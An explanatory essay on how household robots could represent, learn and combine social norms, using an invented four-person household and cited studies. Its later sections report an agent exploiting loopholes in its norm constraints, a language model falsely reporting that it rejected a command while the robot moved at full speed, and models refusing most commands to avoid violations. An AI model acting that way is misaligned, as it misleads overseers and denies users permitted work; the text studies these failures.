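# How robots learn and follow the social norms of a household

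## What a household norm is and what a robot must do with one

A household robot does physical work in a home, such as fetching, carrying and tidying, while moving among the people who live there. Those people have expectations about which rooms it may enter, whose things it may touch and when it should keep quiet. They rarely state these expectations because they rarely need to explain them to one another. How a robot could learn and follow them is a question for robotics, psychology and philosophy.

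Take an invented household of four: Ana and Ben, who own the house, their teenage daughter Cleo, and Dev, a lodger. One evening Ben asks the robot to fetch him a charger. The only charger the robot has seen that day is on Dev's desk, and Dev's door is closed. Ben has given the robot a goal, and he has left out all of the following:

- The room is Dev's, and Ben does not decide who goes in there.
- In this house a closed bedroom door means that people knock and wait.
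- Dev works nights and may be asleep, in which case even a knock is unwelcome.
- The charger probably belongs to Dev, so lending it is up to him.
- If the robot does go in, it should not report to Ben on what else it saw.
- Ben would be just as happy with the spare in the kitchen drawer.

A robot's planner turns a goal and an observation into a sequence of actions. Today it is often a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text that can describe a scene and propose actions. Such planners follow norms poorly when nobody states them. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that VLM planners followed the norm of avoiding private rooms in 0.7% of simulated trials without guidance and in 71.3% with the rule stated.

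### Norms and expectations

Most of the things Ben left out are norms. A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect each other to follow, and they may object when someone breaks it. A household norm is one shared by the people in a single home. It applies to everyone who meets its conditions, which can include guests and robots.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), explains norms by the expectations of the people who follow them. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what others do, such as Cleo's belief that the rest of the family knock at Dev's door. Normative expectations are beliefs about what others think one should do, such as Cleo's belief that the family expect her to knock too. Cleo prefers to knock as long as she holds both beliefs, and she might stop if she lost either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social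 Norms* (2011) gives a domestic example of such a conditional preference, a flatmate who keeps the shared bathroom clean as long as he believes the others do.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) gives a definition closer to engineering. A norm is an instruction to perform, or not to perform, action A in context C, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. This definition emphasizes what people do and demand, while Bicchieri's emphasizes what they believe about each other. The difference matters in practice because a robot can count how often people knock at Dev's door, but it has to ask or infer what Cleo thinks her mother expects.

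Definitions differ on whether people must actually follow a norm for it to exist. Suppose all four members of the household think that whoever cooks should wipe the hob, and all four know that the others think so, but nobody wipes it. This is a norm on the account of Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside Bicchieri's, because that account requires only shared attitudes and knowledge of them. It is not a norm on Malle and colleagues' definition, which also requires that enough people follow it. A robot built strictly on their definition would stop wiping the hob too, and nobody in the house would think it right to stop. The word "enough" is also somewhat awkward for a home, though it suits a town. In a house of four, one dissenter is a quarter of the population, and Dev's view about his own room surely counts for more than a quarter.

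The hob example shows why researchers distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people usually do, from injunctive norms, which are what people think ought to be done. The two usually change together, but Malle and colleagues point out that demand for a behaviour can stay strong while compliance declines. A robot that learned only from what people do would miss that continuing demand.

An action's deontic status is its standing as permitted, required or forbidden. In this house, putting the bins out on Thursday evening is required of whoever is at home, playing the kitchen radio at noon is permitted, and reading Cleo's diary is forbidden. A sanction is a response to a violation, such as Ana's frown when Ben answers his phone at dinner. Bicchieri lists heavier sanctions, from gossip to ostracism. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition because a norm that everyone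 follows may never provoke one. A robot therefore cannot conclude that a house has no norms because it sees no sanctions there.

A waiver is permission, from someone entitled to give it, to do what a norm otherwise forbids. Dev can waive the norm about his door by texting the robot to go in and take the charger. Ben cannot waive it, even though he owns the house. Dev's message does not give the robot permission to go into the wardrobe.

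### Habits, safety limits, commands and preferences

Several other things shape what happens in a home and look like norms to an observer. Ana drinks her first coffee on the back step every morning. This is a habit, because she would do it whatever the others did and nobody would object if she stopped.

A cap on how fast the robot's arm may move near a person is a safety limit rather than a norm. The manufacturer sets it to prevent injury, it applies whether or not anyone in the house knows about it, and no resident can waive it. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard test) for simulated household robots, also separates safety from norms. It has 100 episodes that test safety, such as a request to bring a hot teapot to a young child, and another 100 that test norms.

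Ben's request for a charger is a command, which one person gives to one listener and which ends once the charger arrives. The norm about Dev's door existed before Ben spoke and applies to Ben too. A command and a norm can be worded the same way. If Ana tells the robot not to vacuum before nine, she may be giving an order for today or telling it about a norm.

A preference is what one person likes or wants, and that person can change or waive it alone. Malle and colleagues contrast preferences with norms using the example of a café, where many people take milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but do demand that others queue.

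### Four kinds of household norm

| Kind | Example in this house | In force when |
|---|---|---|
| Where the robot may go | Stay out of a closed bedroom | The occupant has not let the robot in |
| What may happen at which time | No vacuuming after ten at night | Anyone is at home |
| How to use things | Ask before borrowing Cleo's headphones, and put them back | Someone other than Cleo wants them |
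| How to treat people | Do not interrupt a person on a call | The call is not about an emergency, and neither is the interruption |

The charger example involves all four kinds of norm: those about a room, a sleeping hour, a borrowed object, and the tact owed to both Dev and Ben. Zhao and colleagues sort their scenarios into five dimensions. One of these, public rules, mostly concerns life outside the home, such as crossing the road at the crossing. Kim and colleagues note that norms may come from a country, a community or a single family, so two households on the same street may agree about queueing but differ about wearing shoes indoors.

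The right-hand column of the table gives each norm's context, meaning the place, time, people and activity that determine whether it applies. Robotics researchers have used the word "context" loosely. In *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025) examined 58 papers that made substantial use of the term "social context" and found that only four defined it, one of them as the angle at which two agents approach each other. A norm is activated, or comes into force, when the present situation meets its conditions. Most household norms are defeasible, meaning they hold by default but give way to recognised exceptions.

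### What norm competence requires

Malle and colleagues ask what a machine would need to hold norms roughly as people do, and part of their answer concerns planning. A prescription should give the agent a goal, with a priority that depends on how strongly people demand it. A permission confirms a goal the agent already has, and a prohibition stops the agent from pursuing a goal when some step or result is banned. Checking every step of every possible plan against every known norm would soon take too much computation, so they suggest that the agent compare a new goal with the short list of things the context prescribes and ask a question when the goal is not on the list.

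The agent must also recognise which context it is in. It could use several features to identify the context, such as a bedroom at night, and then load the norms for it. Alternatively, single features, such as someone else's phone, could each trigger their own norms without the agent identifying the overall context. In 2019 Malle and colleagues judged that machines could not recognise the relevant relations, such as a person in a certain role doing a certain thing in a certain space. VLMs have since made much of that judgement outdated. In LUDIUS, a test by Kim and colleagues, every frontier model except the older GPT-4o passed between 77% and 87% of the episodes on norms that the test had supplied explicitly. The test makes recognition easier than a real home would, however. Its software identifies the speaker and labels familiar faces for the model, and its norms come from one family's celebration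 of Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year.

Each norm needs two numbers, prevalence and normative demand. Prevalence is the share of people who follow the norm. Observation alone will seldom yield a good estimate, so the designer supplies a starting value and the robot revises it by watching and asking. Normative demand is how strongly people insist on the norm, which the robot can estimate from how consistently they comply, how forcefully they speak and how sharply they react to a violation. Malle and colleagues put demand on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). English already has phrases for intermediate values, such as "frowned upon", which is weaker than "forbidden". When every available action breaks some norm, the robot should use the demand values to choose the action whose violations are least serious in total.

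Finally, a robot needs some way to organise its norms. Malle and colleagues propose a network with widely shared norms at the centre and links between norms that tend to come into force together. They draw on initial research in which people named the norms for everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path. Of the prescriptions people named, 95% applied to only one scene. Agreement fell from 94% for the most widely shared norm to 21% for the eighth. Malle and colleagues give no sample sizes for these figures. More norms may well apply across scenes in a home, where a family moves between kitchen and sofa all evening.

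They name four kinds of evidence from which a robot can learn norms: explicit instruction, other people's behaviour, the consequences of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval. They doubt that observation alone would be enough, and recommend that designers install a starting set of norms for the robot to extend and correct. They also want the norms represented explicitly. An agent that has learned only which action scores best cannot tell Ben why his charger has not arrived, and cannot detect when two norms conflict.

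### Updating a belief and choosing a plan

Evidence about norms is seldom conclusive, and Bayesian updating is the standard arithmetic for revising a belief by degrees. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that the household has a norm against entering Dev's room when the door is closed. This is the prior, and as odds it is 1 to 4. The robot then sees Ana knock, get no answer and walk away. If the norm exists, the probability of her doing so is 0.9. If it does not, the probability is 0.3, since she may only have wanted a word with Dev. These two figures are the likelihoods, and the rule for combining them with the prior is:

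posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood if the norm exists ÷ likelihood if it does not)

The posterior odds are therefore 1/4 × 3, or 3 to 4, which is a probability of 0.43. The next day Cleo knocks, as her mother did, and the probability rises to 0.69. Then a visitor who knows nothing about the house walks in without knocking, and Dev tells her off. If the robot thinks such a reproach is ten times as likely with the norm as without it, the odds become 22.5 to 1 and the probability 0.96. The reproach multiplies the odds by 10, slightly more than the two knocks together, which multiply them by 9. This calculation treats the observations as independent, so it overstates the evidence for the norm if Cleo was only copying Ana.

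The other tool is a planner that maximises reward under constraints. Researchers often set the problem up as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the world, the robot's available actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for the results. Suppose delivering the charger earns 10 points and each minute taken subtracts 1. Walking into Dev's room takes two minutes and scores 8. Knocking and asking takes five minutes and succeeds with probability 0.8, so its expected score is 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3. Without a constraint, the planner chooses to walk in. A constraint rules out that plan regardless of its score. The planner then picks the plan with the highest expected reward among those whose expected violations stay within a limit, which is zero for a strict norm.

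The designer can instead combine the two tools by subtracting a penalty for violating the norm, multiplied by the probability that the norm exists. Suppose the penalty is 6 points. After Ana's knock, walking in still scores 8 − 6 × 0.43, or about 5.4. That is more than the 3 points for asking, so the robot goes in. It also goes in after Cleo's knock, when the score is 3.8. The score falls below 3, to 2.3, only after the reproach. This penalty is too low, because the robot respects Dev's door only once it has heard someone get into trouble over it. A penalty of 12 would have kept it out from Ana's knock onwards.

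Strict constraints leave the robot with no acceptable plan when two norms conflict. If Dev is out, his alarm clock is ringing and Ana is asleep next door, the robot will break a norm whether or not it enters his room. It must again compare how bad each violation would be.

### The steps of the task

To follow the norm about Dev's door, a robot must do five things. It must represent the norm in a form its planner can use, including the action, its deontic status and the conditions. It must learn the norm from what people say, do and object to. It must delimit the norm by finding out whether it is the household's or only Dev's wish, and which people, rooms and objects it covers. When Ben asks for the charger, the robot must activate the norm by matching the closed door to the norm's conditions and checking for an exception or a waiver. Finally, it must act. If Dev is likely to be awake, it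 knocks and asks him. Otherwise, it goes to the kitchen drawer.

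## Ways to write a norm down for a robot

Before a robot can follow the norm about Dev's door, someone has to put it into a form that the planner can use. In English, the norm is to knock and get permission before entering a closed bedroom. That sentence combines a place, a condition on the door, a prohibition, and two actions that must come in order. It doesn't specify how sure the robot should be that the household follows the norm. Researchers have five main ways of writing such a norm, and each leaves something out.

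### A frame

A frame is a record with named slots. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, give every norm four of them. Filled in for the bedroom, a frame looks like this:

```
behaviour:   enter without permission
context:     closed bedroom
evaluation:  impermissible
prevalence:  rarely
```

The evaluation slot holds the deontic status, which is obligatory, optional or impermissible. It can also hold "permissible", which covers obligatory and optional, or "omissible", which covers optional and impermissible. The prevalence slot runs from "continuously" through "often", "sometimes" and "rarely" to "never". A frame needs a behaviour and at least one of evaluation or prevalence. The context can be empty, in which case the norm holds everywhere.

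Separate slots for evaluation and prevalence distinguish what people think they ought to do from what they usually do. Olson and Forbus call a norm injunctive if its evaluation is obligatory or impermissible, and descriptive if its prevalence is "often" or "continuously". Their example is cheating, which most people condemn but which still happens often. Similarly, if people think they should wipe the hob but never do, the norm's evaluation is "obligatory" and its prevalence is "never".

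The bedroom norm fits a frame less well. Olson and Forbus's system fills the slots with single actions and types of location from a fixed vocabulary. A closed bedroom is a location in a particular state, and "enter without permission" combines an action with whether something happened earlier. A designer can add both as new concepts, but they are only labels, and the frame doesn't record that knocking is the way to get permission. Frames need very little computation, since the robot only looks them up. It can also search them by any slot, for example to list every place where eating is impermissible. People have to build the vocabulary, which takes much more work.

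### A deontic rule with an uncertainty interval

A rule can carry several conditions at once, along with a measure of the evidence for it. In the format of Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, the bedroom norm might read:

[0.4, 0.7] :: closed(bedroom), not permitted(robot, bedroom) ⟹ forbidden enter(robot, bedroom)

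The two numbers come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning with incomplete evidence. It starts from a list of mutually exclusive answers, here that entering is forbidden, optional or required. The robot distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of these answers. Mass on a single answer is evidence for that answer, while mass on a larger set is evidence that does not distinguish between its members. Olson and Forbus describe a child who sees another customer drop peanut shells on a restaurant floor without anyone objecting. The child has learned that dropping shells is optional or required, but not which.

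Two quantities follow for any set of answers A:

- Belief is the mass on A and on sets inside it: Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all B contained in A.
- Plausibility is the mass on every set that overlaps A, which equals 1 minus the belief in the other answers: Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A).

In an invented example, the robot puts 0.4 of the mass on "forbidden", 0.3 on "optional", and the remaining 0.3 on the full list because it does not know which applies. The belief that entering is forbidden is 0.4, and the plausibility is 0.7 because only the 0.3 on "optional" counts against it, so the interval is [0.4, 0.7].

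The midpoint is 0.55, and a robot that stored only this number would lose the difference between three situations:

| Interval | Evidence for | Evidence against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.54, 0.56] | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| [0.4, 0.7] | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| [0.1, 1.0] | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the top row, the robot has plenty of evidence, but it is divided, so more watching will change little. In the bottom row, the robot has hardly any evidence, so asking Dev one question could settle the matter. With [0.4, 0.7], a question is still worth asking, but the robot should expect some people in the house to disagree with the answer.

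Two published examples show the same contrast, with intervals that both centre on 0.5 but differ in width. *Learning Norms via NL Teachings* (Olson and Forbus) combines two contradictory statements about cheating, each with a mass of 0.9, and the resulting interval for the belief that cheating is impermissible is about [0.47, 0.53]. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle), a simulated agent with no data on drinking in a library stays at [0, 1].

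A narrow interval can still be wrong. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle had two simulated agents learn from people's answers while moving from a library into a boardroom. Of the people asked, 42% thought talking was permitted in the library. The agent that always had its correct location ended with the interval [0.27, 0.64], which contains that figure. The other agent's location was uncertain near the boardroom, so it counted some boardroom evidence towards the library. Its final interval, [0.57, 0.78], was narrower but excluded the figure.

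Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm can require a lot of computation because it treats every combination of yes and no answers about the norms in one context as a separate hypothesis. That makes 16,384 hypotheses for 14 actions and twice as many for 15. The rule also leaves out knocking. It treats permission as simply true or false, so another part of the robot has to handle getting permission and record whether Dev gave it.

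### A penalty or a hard constraint

A designer can also build the norm into the planner's arithmetic. In a Markov decision process, let r be the reward at each step t, and let c be 1 at any step where the robot enters a closed bedroom without permission and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less, and E stands for the expected value. The penalty version is:

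maximise E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λcₜ)]

Here λ is the price of one violation. The constraint version keeps the two sums apart:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here d is the limit on expected violations.

The earlier charger example shows the difference. It uses the same invented times and chances of success, with no discount. The robot is now certain of the norm, and the penalty is 12.

| Reward for the charger | Walk in, with penalty | Ask first | Choice with penalty | Choice with d = 0 |
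|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4 | 3 | Ask | Ask |
| 45 | 31 | 31 | Either | Ask |
| 60 | 46 | 43 | Walk in | Ask |

If Ben's errand is worth more than 45 points, the robot will break the norm to do it. Raising the penalty to 100 only raises that threshold to 485. Any finite penalty has such a threshold, and the designer may not know what rewards the robot will meet later, for instance if Ben learns to mark every request as urgent. With a hard constraint and d = 0, no reward is large enough to make the robot break the norm.

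Sometimes a household wants a penalty rather than a hard constraint. Interrupting Ana's phone call is bad, but it is worth doing if the bath is about to overflow. A hard constraint would forbid that too unless the designer had written the exception into c. The designer also has to choose the limit d carefully. If d is 0.1 for each evening, the robot can walk in on Dev one evening in ten and still satisfy the constraint. If d is zero, the constraint can rule out every useful plan when the robot's camera sometimes mistakes a closed door for an open one.

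Both versions depend on how the designer defines c. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits loopholes in its norms much as other agents exploit a badly specified reward. A robot could nudge Dev's door ajar from the corridor and then go in, and c would stay at 0 because the door was no longer closed. Alcaraz also objects that training an agent with penalties doesn't guarantee what it learns, including which norms it favours when they conflict.

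A penalty adds little computation to planning, while a constraint makes the problem somewhat harder to solve. Either way, the robot's description of the current state must include whether it has knocked and whether Dev has answered. Otherwise the planner cannot distinguish a polite entry from a rude one.

### A temporal-logic formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) provides that memory by adding operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some future step", and "p U q" means that p holds until q does. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses LTL to write norms for a simulated vacuum cleaner, including one against talking to a person until that person has stopped talking.

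The standard "until" has a catch, because it requires q to happen eventually. If Dev never answered, a formula with U would count as broken even though the robot had stayed outside all night. A weaker version, W, drops this requirement. With it, the bedroom norm becomes:

G (shut → (¬enter W (knock ∧ (¬enter W granted))))

Whenever the door shuts, the robot must not enter until it has knocked and someone has then granted permission. Mistakes in a formula like this are easy to make and hard to see. "Shut" is true only at the moment the door closes. If the designer had written "closed" instead, the formula would require a new knock at every moment the door stayed closed, and the robot would break the norm by going in after Dev had called "come in". Even with "shut", the formula doesn't cover a door that was already closed when the robot was switched on.

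To plan with a formula, Kasenberg and Scheutz convert it into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how far the sequence has got. The automaton for the bedroom norm needs four states: waiting for a knock, waiting for an answer, free to enter, and violated. The planner then works with every combination of the home's state and the state of each norm's automaton, so a home with 1,000 states and ten such norms gives about a billion combinations. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the time and memory their method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms, and they tested it on no more than four.

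An LTL formula is either true or false, and it can't express uncertainty or importance. This is a problem when a norm is impossible to keep. If a robot must keep every room clean at all times and someone keeps making a mess, every plan fails, so the formula gives the robot no basis for choosing between plans. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend a norm for a step, with a penalty equal to the norm's weight. They set the weight at 1 for cleaning, 5 for not interrupting, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for preventing injury. In one scenario, there is broken glass on the floor and a person is on the phone. Warning the person and then leaving the glass has an expected penalty of about 104, compared with 200 for vacuuming it up, so the robot interrupts the call. The weights make the method usable, but they also reintroduce a numerical penalty for breaking each norm.

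LTL also can't specify lengths of time. A norm such as "knock and wait half a minute" needs signal temporal logic, whose operators include time limits. *STeP* (2026) derives such formulas from language and uses them to guide a robot arm. On manipulation tasks with added requirements, it finished the task and met every requirement in 80% of trials, compared with 14% and 20% for two other systems. It still broke a requirement in 20% of trials, so writing a norm in logic did not ensure that the robot followed it.

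Few households will write their own formulas, so a language model would have to translate for them. *LTLCodeGen* (2025) handles indoor instructions such as visiting the desk and then the couch while avoiding the chair. Ordinary speech can be much harder to translate. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) tested an existing tool on real navigation instructions and got a valid formula from fewer than 5% of them, though the tool ran on GPT-3.5, which is now old. A valid formula can also mean the wrong thing, as the slip between "shut" and "closed" shows.

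### A sentence in the prompt

The easiest method is to write the norm in English in the prompt of the language model that plans the robot's actions, so Ana can add a norm by typing it. This needs no special vocabulary or formula, and it can express norms that nobody knows how to formalise, such as being tactful about what the robot saw in Dev's room.

Stating the rule works only partly. In the private-room trials by Zhao and colleagues, it made most plans compliant, but the planner both followed the rule and reached the goal in only 47.3% of trials. In roughly another quarter, the planner stayed out of the bedroom but did not complete its task.

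*SENTINEL* (2025) found that safety rules in the prompt made household plans safer for nearly all the models it tested, whether the rules were in plain English or in LTL. It still concluded that keeping steps in a safe order, a particular weakness, needs something beyond prompting. Putting a formula in the prompt does not make a language model check its plans against that formula, as a formal planner would.

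A model can also stop following the rules in its prompt over a long session. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, gave four language models five numerical safety rules, such as moving at no more than 30% speed within a metre of a person. Each model handled simulated commands in sessions of 100 turns. Over five sessions with the full conversation kept in view, Gemini 2.5 Flash committed no violations, Claude Haiku 4.5 committed 4, GPT-4o-mini 19, and the small local model qwen3:8b 156. In one violation, GPT-4o-mini reported that it had rejected a command while the robot moved at the full requested speed. Shortening the conversation history nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's violations.

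These are small or older models, and current ones would probably do better. But even a score of no violations in 500 turns is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%, if turns are independent. At that rate, a household robot that took 200 turns a day would break a rule about once a day. The prompt contains neither an estimate of this rate nor a record of how strong the evidence for the norm was.

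The models also refused too many commands. When a person was nearby and the commanded speed was too high, the right response was to slow down, but all of the models often refused to move at all. A larger local model reached zero violations in simulation by refusing 62% of commands. The cloud models typically took four to six seconds to respond when given the full history, which is acceptable for a robot at a bedroom door but too slow for stopping a robot's arm.

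Bajrami and colleagues sensibly advise letting ordinary software enforce the rules that sensors can check and leaving the language model the ones that need interpretation. They also argue that a model that cannot keep to a numerical limit cannot be trusted with vaguer rules. That seems too hasty, since a language model may well be better at judging whether Dev sounds annoyed than at comparing a speed with a threshold.

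### Choosing and combining forms

The best way to write down a household norm depends mostly on whether order matters, whether a violation can ever be justified, and whether the robot's sensors can detect a violation.

| Norm | Suitable form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knock before entering a closed bedroom | Temporal formula, enforced as a hard constraint | Order matters, and an errand should not buy entry |
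| No vacuuming after ten at night | Hard constraint | A clock can check it |
| Ask before borrowing Cleo's headphones, and put them back | Temporal formula with a deadline | "Eventually" would allow the robot to return them next year |
| Do not interrupt a person on a call | Penalty, with a prompt sentence | Urgency can outweigh it, and judging urgency takes interpretation |

A frame is a better place than any of these forms to store what the robot has learned about the norm. Olson and Forbus attach Dempster-Shafer intervals to the frame's evaluation and prevalence slots. The robot can then use the frame to generate a sentence for the planner's prompt and a formula for a separate monitor that checks each proposed action. *SafeMind* (2025) reports that timing rules are hard to capture in text, and uses a run-time check of this kind to veto actions that break them. *RoboSafe* (2025) also makes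 the agent replan after a timing violation. The monitor does not need to search over all possible plans, so it avoids most of the computation required to plan with many formulas, but it may detect only late that a plan has reached a dead end.

An interval is hard to turn into a constraint, because a monitor either blocks the door or does not. Olson and Forbus count a norm as believed when the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9. The midpoint of [0.4, 0.7] is 0.55, so by that test the robot has no norm about Dev's door. For a prohibition that protects someone's privacy, it would be better to go by plausibility and keep the robot out until there is good evidence that entering is allowed. The robot would then ask when the interval is wide. Ben would wait longer for some chargers, but the robot would not have to learn the norm by walking in on Dev.

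Generating every form from one frame also makes waivers easier to handle. When Dev texts that the robot may come in tonight, the robot changes a single record, which updates both the prompt and the monitor. If the two were written separately, the planner could keep sending the robot to a door that the monitor would not let it open.

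## Learning norms by being told and by asking

A robot learns a norm most quickly when someone states it. Ana can say "don't vacuum before nine" in two seconds, while a robot that only watched might wait weeks for evidence of the same norm. But people leave things out, disagree with one another, and get tired of questions. The robot has to judge how much to rely on their answers, how to combine them, and which questions are worth asking.

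### What people say when someone asks

In their first experiment, Sarathy and colleagues showed 100 online participants four pictures each, from a set of eight everyday scenes that included a library, a beach, a boardroom and a jogging path. Participants had 60 seconds per picture to type what people are allowed to do there, not allowed to do, or supposed to do, depending on their group. For the library, 84% of the group asked what is allowed wrote "reading" and 68% "studying", but only 32% wrote "being quiet". The answers depended heavily on the scene. The seven most common permitted actions for each of the eight scenes made 56 in total, and only 5 of these appeared for more than one scene.

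In the second experiment, 360 people judged 14 actions for each picture, one at a time. Seven actions came from the list for that scene and seven from the lists for other scenes. People asked whether an action was permitted said yes to 97.2% of the scene's own actions and 66.1% of the others.

People recognise far more norms than they can list in a minute. If the robot asks Cleo an open question about the kitchen rules, she will name a few, and the robot should not take her silence about the rest as permission. It can learn many of the others by asking about particular actions.

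Prohibitions are harder to collect this way. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) compared them with prescriptions in the same two tasks. People listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene. When asked whether a particular action was forbidden, they said yes between 70% and 82% of the time, and only slightly more often when the prohibition came from that scene's own list than from another scene's. For prescriptions, they said yes more than 90% of the time for the scene's own list and about half the time for the others. Many of the prohibitions borrowed from other scenes may really apply, since some actions, such as shouting, are unwelcome in most places. Still, a robot that went through a list asking whether each action is forbidden would probably learn too many prohibitions.

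None of the eight scenes is a home. Agreement also seems to fall when people have to apply a norm to particular objects. In *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), participants chose which object a robot should pick when a norm could settle the choice, such as cleaning the dirty items in a cleaning task. The results cover questions where the object the norm favoured won or tied for the most votes. Even on these questions, only 37% to 65% of answers, depending on the norm, named that object alone. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, never exceeded 0.22.

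### Learning from yes and no

Sarathy and colleagues used the answers from their second experiment to test a learning algorithm. For each norm, the algorithm keeps an interval from belief to plausibility, which starts at [0, 1]. Each person's answer then moves both ends of the interval by a weighted average:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given this answer

Plausibility changes in the same way, and the two weights add up to 1. A clear yes counts as the interval [1, 1] and a clear no as [0, 0]. If p₂ is 0.1 (an invented value), a yes moves the interval from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and a subsequent no moves it to [0.09, 0.9].

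The test used six actions in the library and six on the jogging path, with four, including running, common to both. After 30 people's answers for each place, the intervals had narrowed around the share of people who said yes, and the algorithm treated running in the library separately from running on the path. This was a fairly easy test because the target was the average of the answers the algorithm had just processed, which a simple count would also have found.

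The interval's width shows how much evidence there is, but not how much people agree, because any answer shrinks it by the same factor. In the companion paper by Sarathy and colleagues, a simulated agent that always knew its location learned ten norms from data. All ten intervals were between 0.36 and 0.38 wide, although the share of people saying yes ranged from 32% to 100%.

This method suits a crowd better than a family. With p₂ at 0.1, answers from all four members of the household would still leave an interval 0.66 wide. Raising p₂ to 0.5 would narrow the interval quickly, but the last person's answer would then carry half the total weight.

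### Combining two people's statements

Olson and Forbus use Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine evidence in Dempster-Shafer theory, for norms that people state in English. The rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in. Their system classifies a norm as obligatory if the statement uses "should" or "must", optional if it uses "can" or "may", and impermissible if it uses "do not". Each statement adds a mass of 0.9 to one status and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, because statements are never fully trusted.

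The system found a norm in all 100 test sentences that stated one, and mistakenly found a norm in 4 of the 135 that did not. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The sentences were simple, such as "You should not eat in the bathroom." Ana is more likely to say "I'd rather you didn't do that now", which is harder to interpret and may not state a norm.

Suppose Ana says that the robot must not vacuum before nine and Cleo says that it may. In this invented example, Ana's word puts 0.6 on "forbidden" and 0.4 on "unknown", which leaves both answers open. Cleo's word puts 0.5 on "permitted" and 0.5 on "unknown". Dempster's rule multiplies each of Ana's masses by each of Cleo's and gives the product to whatever answer is compatible with both:

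| | Cleo: permitted (0.5) | Cleo: unknown (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: forbidden (0.6) | conflict, 0.30 | forbidden, 0.30 |
| Ana: unknown (0.4) | permitted, 0.20 | unknown, 0.20 |

Vacuuming before nine cannot be both forbidden and permitted, so the product of those two masses is conflict, written K. The rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − K, so that the masses add up to 1 again. This division is called normalising. In general, for any set of answers C:

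m(C) = Σ m₁(A) m₂(B) / (1 − K), summed over all A and B whose overlap is C

Here K is 0.30, so the belief that early vacuuming is forbidden is 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. Its plausibility also includes the unknown mass, so it is (0.30 + 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.71.

If Cleo had agreed with her mother, with the same mass of 0.5, there would be no conflict. The belief would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, which is higher than either statement gives alone, and the plausibility would be 1. As with the knocks at Dev's door, 0.80 is too high if Cleo is only copying her mother. Repetition causes the same problem. If Ana reminded the robot twice and it counted each reminder separately, its belief would rise from 0.6 to 0.94 even though it had learned nothing new.

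### What normalising hides

After normalising, the robot has no record that Ana and Cleo disagreed. One unsure person who put 0.43 on "forbidden", 0.29 on "permitted" and the rest on "unknown" would have produced the same numbers. If one person is unsure, the robot can ask someone else, but if Ana and Cleo are both fairly sure, it should find out why they differ. Ana may have been thinking of weekends and Cleo of school days, or the household may have no shared norm about early vacuuming, in which case further answers will not reveal one.

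Normalising can also turn a disputed norm into a confident belief. Suppose Ana and Ben both say that the robot may walk into Dev's room, Dev says that it may not, and each statement gets Olson and Forbus's mass of 0.9. The conflict is 0.89. The rule discards it, which leaves an interval of [0.91, 0.92] for "permitted". This is above their threshold of 0.9 for believing a norm, so the robot believes that it may enter Dev's room, even though Dev objects, because Ana and Ben outnumber him.

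A well-known problem arises when informants put no mass on "unknown". Suppose Ana puts 0.9 on a rule against leaving the hall light on overnight, Cleo puts 0.9 on a rule requiring it, and each puts the remaining 0.1 on "optional". The combination rule then gives "optional" a belief of 1 because it is the only answer they share, even though both think it unlikely. Keeping some mass on "unknown", as Olson and Forbus do, prevents this, but the combined result still doesn't preserve the disagreement. In Olson and Forbus's own example, five people and signs give conflicting advice about eating on a bus. The conflict works out at 0.998, so the final interval of [0.47, 0.48] for "impermissible" rests on 0.2% of the combined mass.

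Sarathy and colleagues chose weighted averaging partly because of such difficulties with conflicting evidence. Another option is to add the conflict to "unknown" instead of discarding it. For Ana and Cleo this gives [0.30, 0.80], which is wide enough for the robot to ask a question. In a home, though, the simplest remedy is to store each person's statements separately. Four people's statements take up little memory, and the robot can go back to them when it learns that Ana meant weekends.

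### When one person changes the rule

Dempster's rule also treats a person's second statement as evidence against the first, even when the second only adds an exception. If Dev says "stay out of my room" and a week later says "you can come in to collect the laundry", the robot should now be sure that it may enter to collect the laundry and must otherwise stay out.

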